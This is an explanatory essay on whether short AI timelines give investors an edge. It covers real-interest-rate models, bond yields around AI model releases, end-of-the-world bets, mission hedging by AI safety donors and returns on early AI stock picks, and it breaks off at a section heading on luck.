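# Does taking short AI timelines seriously give investors an edge over markets?

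## What an edge is, and what interest rates say about AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. People with short AI timelines think it is likely within about ten years. Many of them work on AI safety or give money to it. For years they have debated how to invest on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, and on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good. Posters there repeatedly claim that markets have been slow to take AI seriously, and that someone who saw it coming can profit.

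The standard reply is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably use that information to beat the market. A trader who knows that a share is too cheap buys it, which pushes up the price until the bargain is gone. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis, but nobody knows whether they are too high or too low.

An edge is knowledge or skill that lets an investor earn more than the risk taken would normally return, and not just by luck. High returns alone do not prove an edge. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the safe interest rate divided by how much the return fluctuates. A fund that beats the safe rate by 20 percentage points a year has a ratio of 1 if its returns fluctuate by 20 points, and one third if they fluctuate by 60. Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, multiplies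 both gains and losses, so it leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. It also exposes the investor to a margin call, which is a lender's demand for more cash or collateral when the position falls.

An investor who is right about AI therefore still has to choose an asset whose price moves the right way, withstand its price swings, and get paid while money still matters. Choosing the asset is hard even in the government bond market, where the theory is most explicit.

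### From growth and extinction to interest rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted an argument on the EA Forum about real interest rates, meaning interest rates after expected inflation. Inflation-linked government bonds, which in the United States go by the name of TIPS, show these rates directly. The argument starts from the Ramsey rule, a formula found in one form or another throughout macroeconomics:

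r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate over the same horizon. Time discounting, ρ (rho), is how much less people value consumption later than consumption now, partly because they are impatient and partly because they may be dead by then. The symbol σ (sigma) measures how much people care about keeping their consumption even over time.

With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an economy growing at 2% a year has a real interest rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. If everyone knew that AI was about to raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. People who are sure they will be much richer in a few years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer high interest rates to find a lender.

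The risk of extinction raises ρ. If people think humanity has a 5% chance of dying out each year, ρ rises by about five percentage points and the 3% rate becomes roughly 8%. Chow and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the chance of extinction next year is one half and the interest rate is zero. Someone who borrows $10 expects to repay only $5 on average, and borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. The real rate therefore rises whether investors expect AI to go well or to kill everyone, and an observer doesn't need to know which they expect.

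By comparison, the actual US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and it had been below zero as recently as that March. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

Because nobody is certain about AI, the paper also includes a version of the formula with probabilities. Its timeline comes from Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts many people in AI safety use as a benchmark. She gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% until 2036, then 4% until 2052. The model assumes that its arrival has a 15% chance of causing human extinction and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30%. The 30-year real interest rate is then 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI. Even 2.8% is too high compared with the data, a known defect of such simple models, so the paper emphasizes the gap of about three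 percentage points.

| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

In the last three rows, the rise is close to the yearly probability of transformative AI. A bond pays the same dollar in every future, but that dollar is worth next to nothing to people who are dead or living in abundance. Nearly all of the bond's value therefore comes from futures in which nothing dramatic has happened, and each year of AI risk makes those futures less likely. Whether AI turns out well or badly hardly matters for the same reason. Moving the chance of a bad outcome from 0% to 100% raised the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

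There are two ways to read the gap between model and market. Either investors are right and transformative AI is probably decades off, or they are wrong and there is money on the table. Chow and colleagues lean towards the first and call their argument "the best existing outside view evidence on AI timelines", though only one model among several that a forecaster should use. For readers who prefer the second they did the sums. A three-point rise in rates would take about 12% off the value of $17 trillion of privately held US Treasuries. Counting only the bonds with more than ten years to run, that still comes to about $1 trillion. A believer could short long-dated bonds, that is, borrow and sell them in the hope of buying them back cheaper. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he was doing so. A believer could also borrow at the low rate and give the money to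 AI safety at once. (Critics answered that a winning bet might pay too late to be of use, and that the believers had too little capital to move prices.)

There is decent evidence for the theory's claim that higher expected growth raises real interest rates. The original post plots real rates against later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and shows that higher rates went with faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. It acknowledges that the data points overlap heavily and prove nothing about cause. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds survey forecasts of inflation from 89 countries and uses bursts of valuable patents as a source of surprise about growth. It also finds that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates.

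There is much less evidence on extinction. No one has a record of how existential risk has varied, so the paper relies on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people save less when they expect shorter lives. They are weak evidence about whether investors who fear a catastrophe for everyone would spend down their savings. Those investors might just as easily reason that savings only matter if the world survives, and so keep saving.

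In an appendix, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave four reasons to look at bonds rather than shares. Shares are worthless if AI destroys everyone, so a high share price can only reflect hopes for the good outcome. Even in that outcome, the profits may not reach shareholders, because a company may have capped them or a government may seize them. The first company to develop transformative AI may not be listed on any exchange. And a share price is future profit discounted at an interest rate, so if AI raises the rate by more than it raises profits, shares fall. A commenter replied that these problems are much smaller for semiconductor companies, which are mostly listed and hard for private rivals to displace, and that the useful question is how their shares perform relative to others. That seems right for someone choosing an investment, but it does not help much with inferring the odds of catastrophe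 from a share price.

### How the bet on rising rates has done

The 30-year real rate has roughly doubled since January 2023. Its monthly average rose from 1.42% that month to 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. At an auction on 20 August 2026, the 30-year bond sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that maturity since October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The ordinary 30-year yield was 5.295% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Subtracting the 2.26% expected inflation that Enna calculated in August gives an estimated real rate of about 3% for late November.

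A small change in interest rates causes a large change in the price of a long-term bond. A 30-year zero-coupon real bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment at the end, so its price is that payment divided by (1 + r)^30, where r is the annual real interest rate. If r rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, the price falls by 25%. If someone had shorted such a bond in January 2023, its real value would have fallen by 25% to 30% by late 2026. The drop would have been larger, but the bond also earned almost four years of yield, which the short-seller has to cover. The short-seller's profit also depends on fees, inflation and the interest earned on the sale proceeds.

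So the bet made money, but only after a large loss along the way. The monthly average yield reached 2.48% by October 2023, then fell to 1.95% in December. A fall of that size raises the price of the zero-coupon bond by about 17%, so a trader shorting it with three times leverage would have lost half the stake in two months. A trader who entered at the October peak was still only a quarter of a point ahead in May 2026.

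AI beliefs probably also contributed little to the rise of about one and a half points. If they had caused all of it, the table above would put investors' probability of transformative AI by 2043 between 20% and 45%, well below what people with short timelines believe. Many other factors could also have contributed. The real rate had already climbed about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. As late as March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

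AI does play a role in the 2026 part of the rise, but through borrowing for data centres. Ten-year real yields rose from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*) and to 2.95% by early December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that the increase in ordinary ten-year yields since February was mostly an increase in real ones, so fear of inflation does not explain it. Enna blames the Iran war and heavy government and corporate borrowing. Baker (2026), in *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High*, lists war deficits, borrowing for data centres and the unpredictability of the Trump administration.

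Data-centre borrowing is large, but US government borrowing is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The same report puts US government borrowing at $1.9 trillion for the year, about 6% of GDP. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) argues that public debt is holding yields up. When AI shares fell sharply in early November on worries about data-centre permits and regulation, long Treasury yields barely moved, and Brooks argues they should have dropped if AI borrowing had been the cause. One week is a small sample, and traders may have expected the building to go on regardless, but his reading fits the relative sizes of the two kinds of borrowing.

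The profit from shorting bonds in 2023 is the same whatever made interest rates rise, but the cause matters a great deal in judging whether that profit is evidence of an edge. A trader who expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, but who profited because governments and technology companies borrowed heavily, was mostly lucky.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

A better test is to look at bond yields on days with AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; last revised July 2026) does this for 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points) and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if a release brings transformative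 AI closer.

To test whether this was chance, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and checked how often these produced moves as large as those around the releases. After a correction for testing many maturities at once, the random dates did so about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days either side. The figure rose to 13% with 30 days either side, which is too often to rule out luck.

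They then sorted the releases by whether the median predicted date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved closer or further away. Yields fell clearly in both windows around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and changed little around the 13 where it moved further away. It is odd that yields did not rise around those 13. Their suggested explanation is that these releases were less good news rather than bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the probability rose slightly on average even around these releases.

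Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the typical closed release, as before, but rose by about ten around the typical open one. The pooled effect was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases after which forecasters had moved their dates closer and the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the good-news result of Andrews and Farboodi. With so few events and so much other news in the same weeks, it is reasonable to treat the whole pattern as suggestive.

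If the pattern is real, the standard theory, taken literally, implies that investors responded to each release by expecting less growth, or by thinking an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have to cut expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points, at a time when investors were watching AI improve faster than forecasters had expected. They find these numbers surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

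One explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that tax revenue rises with growth while most government spending does not. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and, if fully priced in, lower ordinary yields by about 70 basis points. Good news about AI would then lower yields even though investors expect more growth. But the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a US default, should fall at the same time, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in those prices.

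Nicholas Decker makes a more basic objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, where he questions the step from faster growth to higher interest rates. Growth can mean more of the same goods, in which case an extra dollar matters less later on, but it can also mean better goods and entirely new ones. If a dollar in 2040 buys things that no sum of money can buy today, people may want to save more for 2040, which would lower interest rates. Decker doesn't estimate how strong this effect is, but AI is the sort of technology that might bring new goods.

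The remaining explanation concerns who gets the money. The economist Ricardo Caballero models an AI boom whose gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their wealth, and the extra savings push interest rates down. Caleb Maresca of New York University reaches a similar result through a different mechanism, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI enriches the owners of risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may consume less. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This type of explanation fits Björkegren's contrast, since a closed model plausibly concentrates the gains in a few companies and an open one spreads them.

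But it is not robust either. A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had found the opposite. In Maresca's model, households expect that whoever is rich when transformative AI arrives will control the AI labour that replaces human workers. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Both models assume that AI speeds up growth enormously, but they differ in how the gains are distributed among households, and that difference is enough to reverse the effect on interest rates. Someone who shorts bonds because they expect transformative AI soon is therefore also betting on how its gains will be shared, and a good forecast of AI capabilities is not much help in predicting that.

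## Why bets on transformative AI are hard to collect, and whether safety advocates should make them

The winner of a bet on transformative AI may have no use for the winnings. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to collect, and if it makes everyone rich, another million dollars changes little. An EA Forum reply to Chow and colleagues used this point to argue that low interest rates are no evidence against short timelines.

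A patient investor would pay $99 today for a machine that takes $1 and later returns $100, plus fair interest for the wait. But if the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives, whoever owns it then gets nothing of value, so nobody should want to buy it the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. The only way to profit from it is to sell it to someone who has not followed this reasoning.

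On these assumptions, a believer should spend more now instead of betting. Interest rates would rise if enough people did so, but no individual is rich enough to move them. The critic estimates that the world's balance sheets total at least $500 trillion and that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates rose. Professional investors have little reason to help push rates up. A LessWrong commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues pointed out that clients pay traders to pick shares that rise, not to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that the clients can decide how much to spend.

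The natural reply is that a trader could take profits early, because interest rates could rise years before transformative AI as more people come to expect it. The critic granted this but argued that the trade then depends on ordinary savers, who have to see transformative AI coming early enough and respond by saving less. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more instead.

The objection is much weaker for shares. An investor in the comments wrote that people who foresaw AI progress had already made a lot of money on Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Each improvement in AI raises expected sales, so these companies can gain value long before transformative AI, even if AI later kills or expropriates their shareholders. The investor also thought property might well keep its value after transformative AI arrives, since governments that want chips and talent have reason to promise their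 suppliers a share of the results. The critic agreed with all of this, and had assumed only for the sake of argument that savings would become worthless.

The backward reasoning also works only if everyone roughly agrees when the last day will come. Investors disagree, so an early believer can usually find a buyer. For example, a trader who bet against long-term bonds in January 2023 could have closed the bet at a profit in 2026, while money was still as useful as ever. But the profit would probably have come from heavy borrowing, not from savers coming to expect transformative AI.

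### Being right with too little money

A separate argument in the 2023 comment threads was that the people who are right about AI may have too little money to correct prices. Suppose investors who expected transformative AI soon had $1 trillion and put it all into chip, cloud and AI companies. At current prices they could buy only a small fraction of those industries, and if their buying pushed prices much higher, a larger pool of investors would sell to them.

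The three researchers who made the interest-rate argument objected that prices need not reflect average opinion. The best-informed traders have the most to gain from trading, so a few of them can set the price. Lithium's use in the hydrogen bomb, for example, affected market prices when most people knew nothing about it. They added that prices can move with hardly any trading if nobody wants to take the other side. The commenter answered that plenty of people did want to take the other side of AI bets, because investors who don't expect transformative AI think the shares are overpriced and sell them.

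The commenter cited the 2020 US presidential election as a precedent. Many effective altruists made money on prediction markets by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the result. Well-informed traders had a strong incentive to correct the odds, but partisan money outweighed theirs in the short term, and winning left them with only slightly more capital to correct the next mistake. The researchers replied that government bond markets are orders of magnitude larger than sites like PredictIt, which capped each trader's position at a few hundred dollars and limited bets against an outcome. The commenter then pointed to crypto prediction markets, which had no caps and showed the same mispricing, though they were inconvenient enough that institutions may have stayed away.

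The election shows that a price can stay wrong for a while when the people who know better are small or face obstacles. It is weak evidence about US Treasuries, whose main traders are large and face no such obstacles. Shares in chip companies fall in between, because large funds can trade them easily but few of those funds took transformative AI seriously in early 2023. If the limited-capital argument holds for these shares, a believer has time to buy them while they are cheap, but profits only when other investors change their minds.

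### Bets on the end of the world

Two people can get around the payout problem by paying the pessimist first, since a pessimist who is right about extinction won't be alive to collect. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

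Caplan's money doubles in 13 years if he wins, which gives the real interest rate:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200, so r = 2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year

Caplan saw his deal with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at higher rates he could double his money elsewhere.

The probability of doom that would justify taking Yudkowsky's side depends on how much someone discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the chance of doom by 2030 must be above 43%. At 3% the threshold is 27%, and at 5.5% it is zero. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. Someone who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% after inflation would do better to borrow there, however certain they are of doom.

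Caplan also has to trust that he will get his money. One commenter thought the biggest question was whether both men or their heirs would remember the bet and bother to settle it in 2030. Another doubted that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was independent of his views on AI. Larger bets increase the risk of not being repaid, because the pessimist gains only by spending the money before the end, while the optimist wants enough left over to repay the debt. A house can secure the debt while its owner lives in it, and the investor in the EA Forum thread said that people with short timelines like cheap 30-year mortgages.

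The bet is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, and he wanted Caplan, who had a perfect betting record, to bet that the world would survive. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Nine years later, Greg Colbourn became the next person to accept the same kind of deal, as Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colbourn received $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. The loan has less than four years to run, so the real interest rate is at least about 19% a year. Caplan added that he had never met an AI doomer who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thought anyone who took the view seriously would do.

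A calculation from the 2023 threads suggests why someone who sincerely sees even odds of doom may still have little reason to take out a large loan. Alice has $5 million to spend over 50 years, or $100,000 a year, and learns that there is a 50% chance of the world ending in five years. If every doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, and her savings earn no interest, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan benefits her only about as much as a 3% rise in spending would, so a modest charge for borrowing could cancel the gain.

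### Reasons for worried investors to own AI companies

Shares avoid most of these difficulties, because the buyer does not have to trust a particular person to pay years later and can sell on any trading day. But people who fear AI also have to decide whether they should own shares in the companies building it.

One reason for safety advocates to bet on transformative AI is mission hedging, or holding assets that gain value in scenarios where a donor's cause most needs money. Suppose AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly, and a dollar given to AI safety does three times as much good if progress is quick. A donor can hold a fund worth $1 million either way, or AI shares worth $2 million if progress is quick and nothing if it is slow. Both are worth $1 million on average, but donating the shares does one and a half times as much good on average. This is true even if the market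 has priced the shares perfectly, so the donor doesn't need an edge.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, follows roughly this policy. He invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He reasons that his donations grow with his wealth and that the world needs them more if AI moves faster. He concedes that the policy does not work well if timelines are very short, because he cannot easily sell stakes in private companies.

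The cost of staying out could be large. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated it in the discussion below Todd (2024), *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*. If transformative AI raises AI companies from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares will beat the index about tenfold. An investor who holds the index forgoes 90% of what AI shares would have returned, and one who avoids AI altogether forgoes 95%. These estimates depend heavily on the 5% starting figure. Another commenter noted that seven large technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, already made up about 30% of the S&P 500. If AI companies' share rose from 30% to 50%, their stocks would beat the index by less than a factor of two.

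Workers also have reason to buy AI shares as insurance against losing their wages. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly everything but the preface. In the preface, Chen acknowledges some errors in the paper, including a faulty proposition about when households would block AI, but the pricing model does not depend on that proposition.

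In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. If it happens, total consumption rises by half but ordinary households' share of it halves, leaving them with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what they had. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends reach 3.2 times the old level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. After this loss of consumption, a household values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before (0.75 to the power of −4, where 4 measures its aversion to risk). AI shares pay the most when households most need money, so households bid up the price of these shares. Founders' stakes and other private shares would protect households better, but households cannot buy them.

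If the yearly chance of a leap is 1%, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares 13.3 times. If one leap in five causes extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because nobody would be alive to use the payout. A household that buys AI shares for protection pays extra and should expect a lower average return, as with any insurance. An investor who claims an edge has to think AI shares are still underpriced after other people have bid them up for protection.

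### Reasons to stay out

Critics of owning AI companies worry first that it helps fund the AI race. Buying listed shares probably contributes little, since the money goes to the previous owner. Colbourn, who argued for divestment in the replies to Todd, ranked this concern below conflicts of interest and bad publicity, though he thought divestment could snowball as it did against apartheid South Africa.

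Buying a stake in a young private company is different because the company gets the money. Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, though he accepts that investors known for caring about safety may have helped it recruit. A critic replied that Anthropic might have had a much harder start if the whole safety community had refused to support it. Neither can show what would have happened, but Tallinn's argument looks stronger about funding than about reputation.

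Holding either kind of share creates a conflict of interest. Colbourn compared AI safety donors who hold AI shares to climate donors who hold oil shares. An investor waiting for another tenfold gain has a motive to believe that a pause in AI development is impossible, or that many years remain. Moving the shares into a charitable fund removes the personal profit, but the donor may still want to be the person who gives away a billion dollars. Todd shared the concern about bias and lost credibility. He doubted that it could outweigh a tenfold difference in funds, though he said he felt uneasy about it.

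Todd originally warned about a crash. Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half in both 2018 and 2022, and he put the chance of another halving within a year at about 15%. A crash would shrink giving by the many safety donors who hold AI shares, and it would make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists. Mission hedging is supposed to make this tolerable, because a crash should mean AI is further away. But Todd thought a 50% fall would lengthen his own timelines by only a couple of years, so donors could lose half their money when it was still needed almost as much.

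He argued that selling AI shares would only partly help, since other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too. He suggested balancing them with positions that might gain when AI shares fall, such as bets against long-term bonds, but warned that all of these could lose a lot of money.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. In February 2026 he wrote that the investment would have returned 350 times his money. He had declined because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe, or become biased in the company's favour.

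Dai says he does not regret it, partly because he doubts he could have spent the money well. He often regretted past attempts to direct resources to other people, and he struggles to find anyone whose strategy he trusts. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, was trying to build safe AI, Dai thought it should campaign for a pause. Now that it does, he worries that it is too confident that AI will be misaligned and neglects other dangers. He would want his giving to be clearly beneficial for it to justify the investment. Mission hedging only works if a donor can turn money into safety, so even a 350-fold return would not justify it to someone who doubts this as much as Dai does.

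### Safety donors and Anthropic's share price

Other donors did invest. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provided most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-written reference page, they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. That would remove most of the personal profit, but the size of their future grants would still depend on the company. Coefficient may soon handle much more AI money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as one of the two main expected channels for new AI wealth.

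Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's charitable fund, employee pledges and matching gifts were worth a combined $156 billion at about $95 a share. Within days the price had fallen to $87.64 and the total to $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the total for charity by about $1.6 billion, though much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety.

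The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can revoke the pledge and may have to wait up to a year to sell. The delay is a serious drawback for donors who think the next year or two will be decisive.

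Some of the likely recipients are supposed to monitor Anthropic. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 EA Forum post, asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the groups overseeing it. These groups have different rules on accepting AI industry money, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees. Transformer expects groups that want to stop AI development,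 such as PauseAI, to receive little of the money.

The case for mission hedging is also weaker because safety donors' wealth is already concentrated in AI shares. In December 2024 Todd suggested that people founding new projects should prepare either for short timelines with ten times the funding or for longer timelines with scarce funding. If that is right, one more donor with AI shares gets rich when other safety donors do, and by then the best projects may already have money. A donor whose assets hold up when AI shares crash could be more useful, and so could one who gives early. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that because so much Anthropic money was on its way, his own donations would do more good before it arrived.

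## How the early AI stock picks did, and what the DeepSeek selloff showed

On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user called sapphire posted a list of AI stocks on the EA Forum and LessWrong. GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of LessWrong, records the date, so the picks were not made with hindsight. The list named TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, along with Google, Samsung, Nvidia, Intel and ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. It gave Microsoft, Micron, Meta and Tesla as possible additions. TSMC traded at 17 times its yearly earnings and Google at 19, but Nvidia traded at 55.

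sapphire asked believers in the efficient market hypothesis not to post, and one objected anyway. Nvidia was such an obvious way to bet on AI, this commenter wrote, that its price probably already reflected the case for it. Someone else replied that in stock analysts' reports, progress in language models did not seem to be on anyone's radar.

*How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a LessWrong dialogue hosted by Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, provided a second list a year later. Noah Kreutter, a trader, suggested TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former trader, thought Nvidia looked cheap but avoided TSMC because of the political risk around Taiwan. Will Eden, a biotech investor, preferred broad index funds, since any huge winner would end up in them anyway. He also mentioned SMH, a fund that holds chip companies. Habryka settled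 on a portfolio with about half in broad index funds, a fifth in a technology fund, 3–5% in each of Kreutter's six stocks and a little in options. The dialogue took place in early November 2023, when Nvidia's price had already almost tripled that year, so the second list took less foresight than the first.

### What the picks returned

The table gives the approximate value in early December 2026 of $1 invested at different dates. The Nvidia column combines returns from Total Real Returns (2026) and yennj12's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) with a report in 中财网's *英伟达与博通强势领涨 芯片股一日增5000亿市值* (2026) that the shares were still about 35% below their October high. The index columns leave out dividends and use the closing levels in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) and 정's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 강세에 3일째 상승⋯나스닥 1.31% ↑* (2026).

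| Bought at the end of | Nvidia | PHLX chip index | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $10.7 | $3.8 | $1.9 |
| October 2023 | $3.8 | $3.0 | $1.8 |
| June 2024 | $1.3 | $1.8 | $1.4 |
| December 2025 | $0.8 | $1.4 | $1.1 |

Someone who acted on sapphire's thread within a few weeks did extremely well. In the first row, the market as a whole almost doubled, chip companies did about twice as well as the market, and Nvidia did almost three times as well as chip companies. Believing that AI would be big was enough to choose the chip index, but choosing Nvidia also took either better judgement about companies or luck.

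Peter McCluskey, a full-time stock investor, expected AI to transform the world but passed on Nvidia. In Bayesian Investor's *Investing for a World Transformed by AI*, posted on 30 December 2022, he wrote that markets had mostly not reacted to AI and that the best investments were in hardware. But Nvidia looked expensive next to his other chip shares, and he thought its fans underestimated competition from chips built specifically for deep learning. He also correctly expected AI to need a lot of electricity, so he bought solar companies and builders of power grids. Canadian Solar, one of his two biggest solar bets, lost more than half its value over the next two years, while the grid builder Primoris more than tripled.

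sapphire's own suggested portfolio, in sapphire, in *sapphire s shortform*, put 20% in TSMC, 15% each in Nvidia, Samsung, Google and ASML, and 10% each in Microsoft and Intel. If someone had bought it at the end of 2022, the Nvidia holding alone would have grown to 1.6 times the whole original stake. The other 85% would have had to almost double to contribute as much.

Since then Nvidia, the best-known pick, has become one of the weaker ones. In 2026 it was down about 16% by 2 December, while the chip index was up 36%. SMH, the fund Eden named, returned 133% in the year to 11 June, compared with 99% for TSMC, according to Total Real Returns. Total Real Returns' *AMZN,GOOG,MSFT,VTI* (2026) shows Google up 108% after inflation in the year to 1 June and Microsoft down 3%, although Microsoft had the large stake in OpenAI.

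### Skill or extra risk

In late 2024 a commenter checked the dialogue's suggestions and found that Kreutter's six shares, weighted by company size, had returned about 60% a year. A former hedge fund employee replied that this might just reflect the shares' risk. They said a fair test would compare the shares with the S&P 500, bought with enough borrowed money to fluctuate as much, or compare Sharpe ratios. They calculated a ratio of 2.0 for the six shares and called it pretty good, since their old fund had required an estimated ratio of 2 before making a trade.

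With a safe interest rate of about 5%, a ratio of 2.0 means the portfolio's returns fluctuated by about 27 points a year:

(60 − 5) / 27.5 = 2.0

Neither commenter gave the same ratio for the S&P 500, which was about 2.4. Between early November 2023 and mid-December 2024, the index rose from about 4,370 to about 6,050, or roughly 35% a year with dividends, and its volatility was unusually low, at about 12.5 points a year. An investor who borrowed enough to hold 2.2 times their money in the index would have taken the same risk as Kreutter's portfolio and earned about 70% a year. These are rough figures, but they suggest that Kreutter's 60% return is not evidence of an edge in choosing shares.

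The AI index fund, IRBO, did much worse. It returned about 12% in 2024, when the S&P 500 returned 25%. A general technology fund, IYW, was up 34% that year when the commenter checked. Eden had looked up IRBO during the dialogue and responded to its largest holdings with question marks. They included Meitu, a Chinese photo-app company, and MicroStrategy, which mostly holds Bitcoin, and no holding exceeded 2% of the fund. An investor who was right about AI could therefore have bought an AI fund and earned about half the return of the S&P 500.

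### How much of it was luck

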